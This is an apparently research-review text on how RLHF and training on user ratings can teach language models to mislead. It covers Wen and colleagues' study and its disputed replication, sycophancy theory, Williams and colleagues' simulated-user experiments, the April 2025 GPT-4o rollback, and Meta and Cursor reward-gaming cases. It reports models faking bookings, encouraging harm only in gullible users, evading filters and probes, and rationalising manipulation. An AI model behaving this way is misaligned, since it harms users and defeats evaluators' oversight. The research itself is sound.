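When RLHF picks a policy that is worse than the best one, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. For every history, the apparent return minus the true return, G_obs − G, equals E⁺ − E⁻. The chosen policy has a higher apparent return than the best policy but a lower true return, so its average E⁺ − E⁻ is larger. This means its average E⁺ is higher or its average E⁻ is lower. A higher E⁺ together with the higher apparent return is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower true return is overjustification. The proof assumes that a given history always produces the same record. It also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), an alternative to RLHF that adjusts the policy on people's comparisons without training a separate reward model.

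The gap between apparent and actual performance would close if the evaluator knew exactly which policy produced the record and reasoned perfectly about that policy's consequences. Such an evaluator would expect a policy that hides errors to have hidden some, and would lower its rating when the logs showed no errors. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Their model also understates the risk of deception in RLHF, because it assumes that the record depends only on what happened. An assistant that also describes its own results in words, as chatbots do, can mislead more directly.

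### When feedback can reveal the true reward

Developers who knew how an evaluator forms beliefs could try to infer the true return from the feedback, but their success would depend on how much information the feedback contains. Let B·G be the averages of the return G that the evaluator forms, one for each possible record. Suppose a nonzero function G′ satisfies B·G′ = 0 and is a return function that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. Then G and G + G′ lead to exactly the same choices, and no amount of feedback can distinguish them. Lang and colleagues prove that feedback determines the true return, up to a constant that does not affect which policy is best, if and only if no such G′ exists.

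The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant discarded error messages. If the evaluator considers both equally likely, the learner can infer from the feedback only that the two kinds of success are worth 10 on average. Both could be worth 10, or success could be worth 20 when error messages are discarded and 0 when they aren't. A learner that settles on the second pair of values will discard error messages, even if it models the evaluator's beliefs perfectly.

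In a similar example, the feedback contains enough information to recover the true return. The assistant installs NumPy, a mathematics package, and the log shows no output when the installation succeeds. An evaluator who suspects that no output means the assistant did nothing will push it towards long, detailed logs that the user dislikes. But a learner with the right model of the evaluator can work out from the feedback that the user would prefer the short log.

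Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated evaluator, using two settings for each. Standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version that accounted for what the evaluator could see found it in three of the four cases, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck because the feedback did not determine the answer. They also prove that when the true return is recoverable, a small error in the model of the evaluator's beliefs causes only a small error in the result. Getting such a model is harder, because beliefs differ from person to person and nobody forms a belief about the entire state of a complicated system. The researchers suggest modelling only what people believe about the features they care about, or letting evaluators question the system about those features.

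### An experiment with human evaluators

An evaluator with access to all the evidence may still not have time to read it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a language model better at convincing time-limited evaluators without making it more accurate. The study used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2 answered a two-choice question about a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its answer. In the second, a coding model of similar size wrote a Python program to solve a given problem. A program counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average.

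Training used stand-ins for human approval. For the questions, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of arguments on this task, and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. For the programs, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

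The researchers then paid 35 experienced English readers and 10 students with Python experience to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Correct judgements earned higher pay.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
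|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judgements that were mistaken, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. The bottom row gives the false-positive rate, which Wen and colleagues calculated on problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so better answers cannot explain the rise in people's approval there.

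Reduced effort does not explain the errors either, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the evaluators relied on tests, and some faulty programs passed all of them. When answering questions, both models invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained model's inventions more convincing. The trained model also argued more consistently for its wrong answers, whereas the original model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other.

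As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness. Accuracy rose, and the false-positive rate increased much less than under the stand-in rewards. They concluded that the flaws in the training reward had led the models to exploit human weaknesses. They also tested a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. The probe had detected deliberately planted bad behaviour almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model.

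Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two kinds of task, with a narrow range of evaluators who judged answers only as right or wrong. More detailed feedback might be harder to game.

### The dispute over the result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe a more serious problem, which they found while trying to build on this work. They report that the training code cut off the passages given to the policy so early that, by an AI model's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages at all, so they had no way to recognise a right answer. Training could therefore reward little except sounding right.

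Chandna and colleagues reran the question-answering experiment with the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, had it reason before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. During RLHF, accuracy rose from 49 per cent, about chance, to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer model but again cut the policy's passages short and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. In their rerun of the original set-up, by contrast, accuracy fell as the reward rose.

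The replication also has gaps, because it covered only one of the three settings and no people judged the outputs. In the run that combined the newer model with the original cuts to the text, reward rose while accuracy hardly moved. Wen and colleagues had found that human approval also rose with little change in accuracy, so people might still have found the trained model's wrong answers more convincing.

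The original researchers defend the design as realistic in a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique. They argue that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long article. They accept that the line between intended and unintended effects is debatable. Their defence would justify a reward model that cannot check the facts, but a developer has much less reason to train a policy on questions it cannot answer. On the question-answering task, the experiment supports only the narrow conclusion that RLHF can make a model more persuasive when it has no means of becoming more accurate.

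The programming result is more credible. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect. The evidence is still thin, with only ten evaluators and an increase in their error rate that barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). The critics also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users rather than paid evaluators.

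If people are easy to mislead because their time is limited, help from another AI system might make them harder to fool. Researchers have proposed assistants that break a task into parts, write test cases, criticise an answer or debate it with a rival. In the programming experiment, programs counted as faulty if they failed a more thorough set of tests, so such tests would have exposed them. But when Wen and colleagues reviewed research on these assistants in 2024, they found that most of it had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. Assistants that catch ordinary mistakes may not catch those of a policy that was rewarded in training for getting past evaluators.

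### Why raters reward agreement

Evaluators can reward the wrong behaviour even when nothing is hidden from them. A sycophantic model endorses beliefs the user has expressed, including false ones. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this behaviour in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. In existing data on human preferences, they found that raters were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

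*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), works out when such a preference makes a trained model more sycophantic. In practice, RLHF usually maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, the model as it was before this stage of training. The ideal solution gives each answer y to a prompt x the probability

π_β(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β·r(x, y)).

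Let r be the learned reward, and let β be how heavily reward is weighted in training relative to staying close to the base model. Suppose a prompt contains a false belief, and every possible answer either agrees with it or corrects it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(β·r) over the base model's agreeing answers, and m₀ the average over its correcting ones. Training makes agreement more common if and only if m₁ is greater than m₀.

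Suppose the base model agrees with the false belief 20 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point higher than every correcting answer, or one point lower. The formula gives these rates of agreement:

| β | Reward favours agreement by 1 | Reward favours correction by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 8% |
| 2 | 65% | 3% |
| 3 | 83% | 1% |

Stronger optimisation therefore makes sycophancy worse on prompts where the reward favours agreement, and reduces it where the reward favours correction.

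When scores vary within each group, strong optimisation can do harm that weak optimisation does not. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90 per cent of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10 per cent score 3. Corrections have the higher average, and at β = 0.5 agreement falls from 20 to 17 per cent. At β = 2 it rises to 58 per cent, because the exponential gives so much weight to the few agreeing answers that score 3. A developer who compared only the two groups' average scores would miss this rise.

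Shapira and colleagues trace the average gap in reward to raters' comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the Bradley–Terry formula accurately describes the raters' choices, the reward favours agreement on average exactly when the log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer, averaged across these pairs, are positive. Raters can therefore prefer agreement in most pairs without producing a sycophantic reward. If they choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs, but only 1 per cent of the time in a tenth pair where the correction is very clear, the average is negative because the one strong rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences.

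Raters might favour agreement with the user because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the second reason matters most when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, as chatbot users do.

Researchers have measured how often reward models favour agreement. They added a user's mistake to each of a set of factual questions. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. Because instructions to agree or to correct may produce answers that differ from a model's natural ones, the researchers also checked whether the difference in average score predicts behaviour. They generated several answers to each prompt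 without such instructions and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

### A penalty for agreement

The same analysis suggests a correction. When a prompt contains a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with it. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

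λ = max(0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀)).

In the example where the reward favours agreement by one point, λ is 1. The penalty cancels this advantage, so the trained model agrees 20 per cent of the time, as the base model did. Shapira and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is the closest to what RLHF would have produced without the constraint, among all policies that do not increase agreement. The penalty does not remove the sycophancy that the base model already had.

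A different penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they also derive a single value that prevents an increase on average. They did not train a model with either version. As evidence for the approach, they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made sycophancy less common among the highest-scoring answers. No one has yet tested whether the minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

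The penalty also depends on detecting both agreement and error. A developer has to know which prompts contain a false belief, since penalising all agreement would discourage the model from confirming users' correct beliefs. Agreement can be implicit, for example in the choice of which facts to mention. If the detector makes systematic mistakes, a policy trained against it may learn to exploit them, just as it could exploit a human evaluator's mistakes.

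### Does sycophancy come from pre-training?

Before RLHF, a language model learns to predict text (pre-training) and usually to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Some researchers trace sycophancy to these earlier stages. In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that large pre-trained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. Later studies had conflicting results on whether pre-trained models were more or less sycophantic than the assistants built from them.

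Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that these studies measured two different behaviours. They tested 13 versions of openly available models from five families, taken from successive stages of training, on multiple-choice questions. In one test, the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B". In the other, the user objected after the model answered.

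All the base models shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and they shifted more when it came from a professor than from a stranger described as usually wrong. Later training made some of these effects larger but left the order of influence among the kinds of claim nearly unchanged. In ten comparisons between kinds of claim for each model family and dataset, the difference had the same direction in the base model and its final version in 196 of 200 cases. This deference appears to come from pre-training.

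The pattern was different when users objected to an answer. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every later version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did, even when both had initially been equally certain. Most released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they had been least certain of.

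This behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Preference training then reduced it in one family, Tülu 3, but it kept growing at each stage in another, OLMo 2. Preference training is therefore not the only source of sycophancy. The findings fit Shapira and colleagues' account, in which optimisation makes a model agree more or less often, depending on the reward, but does not create the tendency to agree. However, the families used DPO for preference training, and Yao and colleagues did not measure which answers the preference data favoured, so their results do not test that account directly.

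Yao and colleagues also explain why counting changed answers can make a model appear less sycophantic when it has only become more confident. Later training makes models much more certain of their first answer, so the same claim in a prompt may shift the probabilities as far as before without changing the answer. The researchers studied mainly small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) that answered with a single letter, and they did not test models that reason before answering.

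Even two categories may be too few. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, examined three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text could barely tell the modes apart (57.8 per cent accuracy), but the model's internal activity separated them perfectly from its fourteenth layer onward. A correction aimed at one mode may therefore leave the others in place. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that research on sycophancy does not evaluate how people perceive the responses it labels sycophantic.

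Yao and colleagues' results differ between model families, which suggests that assistants need not give in to users' objections so easily. When the user objected and named a wrong alternative, the final version of OLMo 2 switched to it on all the questions where it had been most certain of the correct answer. The final version of Qwen2.5 switched on only about a quarter of such questions, less often than its base model.

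## What do chatbots learn from their own users' ratings?

A chatbot trained on paid annotators' judgements normally knows nothing about the person who will score a given answer, so it can learn to flatter or mislead only in ways that work on annotators in general. By contrast, a user who presses thumbs up has usually just described a problem, often in detail, and the system may also keep notes on that user from earlier conversations. Training on users' ratings can therefore reward a chatbot for treating people differently, for example by telling one user a comforting falsehood that another would reject. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that some annotators also reveal something about themselves, because they chat with the model before judging it.

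These ratings are useful to companies because they cost nothing, arrive continuously and come from the people who use the product. But they are sparse. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put the share of users willing to give explicit feedback at 1 to 3 per cent, and add that those who do often hold extreme opinions. A thumbs-up also rates only one answer, so the usual method of fitting a reward model to comparisons between two answers does not apply directly.

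### An experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a developer repeatedly retrains a chatbot on user ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already gone through safety training, and built four settings in which bad behaviour could earn good ratings.

| Setting | What the user brings | Why bad behaviour can earn a good rating |
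|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong urge to do something harmful, such as drink, gamble or steal | The user wants encouragement |
| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, which the booking tool fails to complete | The user cannot see the failure |
| Action advice | Uncertainty about trying something risky, such as smoking | A user who goes ahead has a good experience and rates later messages higher |
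| Politics | A question that reveals the user's own opinion | The user likes agreement |

No people took part. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct simulated the users and rated the answers, except in the action-advice setting, where the researchers found it unrealistic and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini instead.

The training method was an iterated version of Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad. Each round has five steps:

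1. The current chatbot holds a batch of conversations with simulated users.
2. The simulator rates the chatbot's messages from 1 to 10. Its probabilities for the ten ratings give a weighted average, which serves as the reward.
3. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations stand in for thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth for thumbs-downs. Out of 160 conversations, that makes ten of each, and the other 140 play no part in the update.
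4. One pass of KTO makes the chatbot more likely to give the answers in the first group and less likely to give those in the second.
5. The updated chatbot starts the next round.

New behaviour appears only when random variation in the chatbot's answers earns a better rating. In early trials, the researchers instead trained the chatbot to imitate the best-rated conversations, which led to similar results more slowly. They conclude that the results come from the feedback rather than from anything specific to KTO.

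### What the model learned

In the first experiments, every user was gameable, meaning that the model could get positive feedback from them through harmful behaviour. The original model behaved well except in some cases of action advice. Within a few rounds of training, it learned harmful behaviour in all four settings, and this behaviour became more extreme as training continued.

In therapy conversations, the trained model encouraged violence, drug use and theft. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of selling medicines from her pharmacy to pay for them. The model called her plan clever and advised her on keeping the stock in order so that nobody would notice. In political conversations, it came to agree with even the most extreme views. When it advised users on what to do, it left out the drawbacks of the risky choice, and many more simulated users went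 ahead.

In the booking setting, the model used three tactics. It told users it had made the booking, kept asking for details as though nothing had failed, or raised doubts about the plan, for instance by asking whether New York was a good idea in this weather.

The false booking works because the user cannot see that it is false, while the therapy answers tell users what they want to hear. Neither requires a lasting change in the user's preferences, so Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper changes. A shorter horizon would not have helped, since the therapy and political conversations already consisted of a single answer and a rating. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm was not much greater than with one or two steps. They attribute this to the weakness of their multi-step method and expect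 better methods to make manipulation more effective.

Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. The researchers tuned the training less carefully for these models, so they regard the Gemma results as a lower bound.

### Two users in a hundred

Some users who confide in a chatbot about gambling probably won't reward it for encouraging them to gamble, so Williams and colleagues mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. Stored notes described the gameable users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harm in that group while giving the rest appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users shrank.

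Some invented ratings show why a small minority is enough:

| | Gameable user | Other user |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage the harmful urge | 9 | 2 |
| Give honest advice | 5 | 8 |

With 2 per cent of users gameable, honest advice for everyone gets an average rating of 7.94, and encouragement for everyone gets 2.14. Encouraging only the gameable users and being honest with the rest gets 8.02. The gain over honesty for everyone is tiny, but it exists whenever some users are gameable and the model can identify them. If the model is unsure about a particular user, encouragement has a higher expected rating than honesty only when the probability that the user is gameable is above 60 per cent.

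A model can tell users apart by almost anything that correlates with how they rate. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the researchers removed the notes about gullibility and made the gameable users fond of red and the others fond of blue. The model learned to sort them by colour faster than it had learned to sort them before. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, both groups' opening messages were identical, so the model could distinguish users only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users, but the poorer clues also led it to do so in 20 per cent of conversations with the others, who would not have rewarded it.

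Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Attackers usually plant backdoors in the training data. In this experiment, ordinary optimisation for user ratings created a backdoor that was triggered by a particular type of user.

### Safety data and filters

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples from two public safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, into every round of training. Harmful behaviour in therapy conversations fell only a little, even when these examples made up 75 per cent of the data.

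The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a filter that could veto conversations before training. The researchers tried a plain instruction to look for harm, a longer list of principles, and a five-point scale of harm with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

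In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming bookings it had not made, but the model learned to steer users away from booking, which they are much less likely to notice. This happened even though the filter's input included the failed tool call and an explicit instruction to count hiding an error as deception.

Filtering failed for two reasons. In therapy talk and politics, the filter removed most of the bad conversations, but the model still learned to give plainly harmful answers from the borderline ones that passed. In booking and action advice, the filter often missed subtle steering, so those conversations stayed in the training data.

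### What tests and reasoning traces showed

Standard tests may not catch such a model before release. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy from Sharma and colleagues' work and a common test of toxic language. Training on gameable users often had no effect on the scores, even when every user in training was gameable. The therapy model trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored no differently from the original model. General test questions seldom contain the cues that set off the behaviour. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the harm in therapy conversations remained, so a developer who relied on the tests would have thought that the remedy had worked.

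Another model can often spot the overt cases by reading conversations like those used in training, but only the developer has access to them. Subtle steering can escape this check too.

The researchers also let a therapy model trained with 10 per cent gameable users write its reasoning on a hidden scratchpad before answering, which it had not done during training. The model reasoned its way to different advice when the same user had different character traits. It almost never reasoned itself out of a harmful answer. It nearly always justified the answer by appealing to the user's own well-being, sometimes by misreading what the user had written, and quite often it expressed a willingness to manipulate the user for their own good. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do.

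The researchers are cautious about treating the reasoning traces as evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer. The finding still suggests that manipulation will be hard to catch by reading the reasoning, since in most of these traces the model presents the harmful advice as kindness.

### How much can simulated users show?

The users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that consistently fails. They argue that, given the 2 per cent result, the simulated users need to resemble only a small minority of real ones, and they give several reasons why some real users would rate answers this way. People like validation, they rate an answer before its consequences appear, and they don't see everything a chatbot does. A few may also want to encourage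 bad behaviour. Testing this on real people would mean repeatedly deploying such models and retraining them on the ratings, which would be expensive and ethically doubtful. The researchers also cite Wen and colleagues' study with human evaluators as support, although its evidence is thin and partly disputed.

The reply deals well with the complaint that most users are not like this, but less well with the differences between simulated and real ratings. The simulator rated every answer, and the notes on each user reliably predicted those ratings. A live system gets ratings for a small fraction of its answers, from people whose weaknesses nobody has written down, so a 2 per cent minority might provide too weak a signal to learn from. In three of the four settings, the same model also wrote and judged the answers, so it may have been exploiting its own quirks, though the Gemma-2 results make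 this less likely. The experiments are meant to show only that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings. Finding out how often it does so in commercial products would require evidence from those products.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was too agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

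The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so in general.

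A small change in weighting can have this effect because, as Shapira and colleagues showed, training increases or reduces agreement depending on whether the total reward favours agreement or correction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a correction one point above a flattering answer and the thumbs signal scores it two points below. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal 1 − w, the correction's lead is (1 − w) − 2w = 1 − 3w. Training then favours the correction by 0.7 points when w is 0.1, and flattery by 0.2 points when w is 0.4. OpenAI did not publish its weights, and neither of its two accounts separates the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes. The case is therefore good evidence that a company's training on several signals produced sycophancy at scale, but weaker evidence about how much user ratings contributed.

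OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were mainly concerned about its tone and style. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Such trials rely partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training, so a model that had learned to win ratings would probably do well in them. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

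The company then said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat issues such as deception and personality as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes offer a new model to volunteers first. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery that users soon tire of, but not with influence that keeps them satisfied. Carroll and colleagues' analysis of horizons suggests that it could even reward slower kinds of influence.

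### Hearts and long conversations

Two papers from Meta describe similar training in more detail. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emojis that users attached to about one in a thousand messages from the Meta AI chatbot. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the hearts. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts had relative to the rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

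| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Saying goodbye is a clear example of how a chatbot can get more positive feedback without serving users better. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Its most heavily trained version sometimes kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. The more visible change was a warmer and more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

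Han and colleagues say that helpfulness and safety were maintained, which is hard to reconcile with a 16 per cent drop in the helpfulness score. They also found that the heart predictor was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. A sycophantic chatbot could exploit these weaknesses, though the live trial measured hearts and not whether users received worse advice.

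*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model that plays characters for users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators supplied the main reward by choosing the more engaging of two answers. Users' behaviour played a smaller part because the researchers found it too noisy. They predicted whether a user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used these predictions only to help choose examples for the model to imitate.

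The company compared each new version with the old one in week-long trials. It measured how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and how much active users used them (depth). Seven of the eight versions released after launch did better, with gains of up to 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. The model also got better at staying in character, with violations of its instructions falling from 26.6 to 5.8 per cent.

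The exception, version 12, shows how a company can notice that it has optimised too hard. On conversations from real users, the reward model rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7 per cent of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65 per cent. On conversations from internal testers the figure was only 43.7 per cent, and in the live trial depth fell by 2.9 per cent. Nie and colleagues now treat a figure above 65 per cent as a warning. This check can detect a reward model that no longer predicts engagement, but it doesn't protect users if engagement itself is a poor guide to what is good for them. The main response metrics Nie and colleagues list, such as length, preachiness and false refusals, do not include sycophancy or dependence.

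Some evidence suggests that the two can diverge. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied chat histories in which some users had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After a message from either side that expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After a message in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience, it was more than 50 per cent longer. The study shows a correlation, and people already absorbed in a conversation may draw out such messages. But a system rewarded for keeping people talking would learn from that correlation whatever its cause, just as Meta's chatbot learned from the correlation between hearts and goodbyes.

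### When users can check the work

Users are harder to fool when they soon find out whether an answer was any good. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, trains its coding assistant Composer on live interactions. It argues that people trying to get work done are less forgiving than a simulated test, so each attempt to game the reward becomes a bug report. According to a daily.dev summary of the company's account, Cursor releases a retrained version every five hours. The assistant's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

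Composer still learned to exploit its reward system. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands to avoid negative rewards. This exploited a rule in Cursor's data processing and didn't require any user to believe something false. Composer also learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. As Cursor says, its argument holds only if the reward captures what users want. The argument is more convincing for code that either runs or doesn't than for marriage advice.

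Developers can also learn from complaints instead of praise. In a set of 88,920 real conversations used in *DRIFT*, users showed dissatisfaction in 12 per cent and satisfaction in 5 per cent. The method pairs each answer that drew a complaint with a new answer from the model, and treats the new one as better. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on a standard test of chat quality from 37.7 to 46.6 per cent. However, complaints can correct only failures that users notice. A user who wrongly believes that the chatbot has booked their flight won't complain until they discover the mistake.

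### Do users reward agreement more than annotators do?

OpenAI's explanation assumes that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked how strong this preference is and whether it extends to claims that deserve correction. They define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, so confirming something true does not count. An AI grader scored how far each answer in three public datasets of human choices agreed with the user, and it matched human labels in about 92 per cent of cases.

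Raters preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where paid workers play the part of users, and 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote. It was 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture diverse values across five countries. Much of the preference concerned claims where agreement was appropriate. The researchers conclude that a general taste for flattery among raters is too simple an explanation of sycophancy.

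The datasets differed more when a user had made an invalid claim about morals or a personal conflict. In these cases, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This is consistent with people being more lenient towards answers that take their own side. But the three groups also saw different prompts and followed different instructions, so the comparison cannot show that being the user caused the difference.

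### Personalisation without further training

A chatbot can also adapt to a user without any new training if the product adds a profile of the user or past conversations to the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written on behalf of an invented person to draw inappropriate agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that person raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The rate rose for all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

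The profile mattered less when a long conversation separated it from the question. After 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and programming, it added 3.87 points. Past conversations also raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.55 points without any profile, even when they came from a different person. The researchers suggest that products should summarise profiles differently, or leave them out when a question calls for a factual correction.

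The people were invented and the questions were designed to provoke agreement, so the figures do not estimate how often memory misleads real users. They do show that current models already adjust their agreement to the person described. The therapy model in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to use this ability to gain reward. If a company trains a model on ratings from conversations with such profiles attached, the model can use the profiles to tell users apart and can earn higher ratings by doing so.

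Williams and colleagues expected the problem to get worse with models fitted to individual users. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a low-compute way to approximate such models without retraining. The method records a model's internal activity during its first answer and again after the user has asked for changes, then takes the difference. It averages these differences over a user's past sessions to get a direction v, and adds a multiple of it, α·v, to the model's activity whenever the model answers that user again. In tests with 40 simulated users, a judge that knew each user's profile preferred the adjusted answers. The intended use is harmless, since most people ask for things like shorter answers or fewer tables. But if someone regularly presses the assistant for reassurance, the average will include that pressure too, and an evaluation based only on what the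 user would prefer would not count this as a fault.

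## Do recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning shift what users want?

Unlike a chatbot, which can flatter its users or lie to them, a recommender system usually writes nothing of its own, so it can influence people only through which items it shows and in what order. In several simulations, RL recommenders have still learned to shift users' preferences towards ones that bring more clicks. But these results depend largely on how the researchers assumed the simulated users would react to what they saw.

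### Why platforms look beyond the next click

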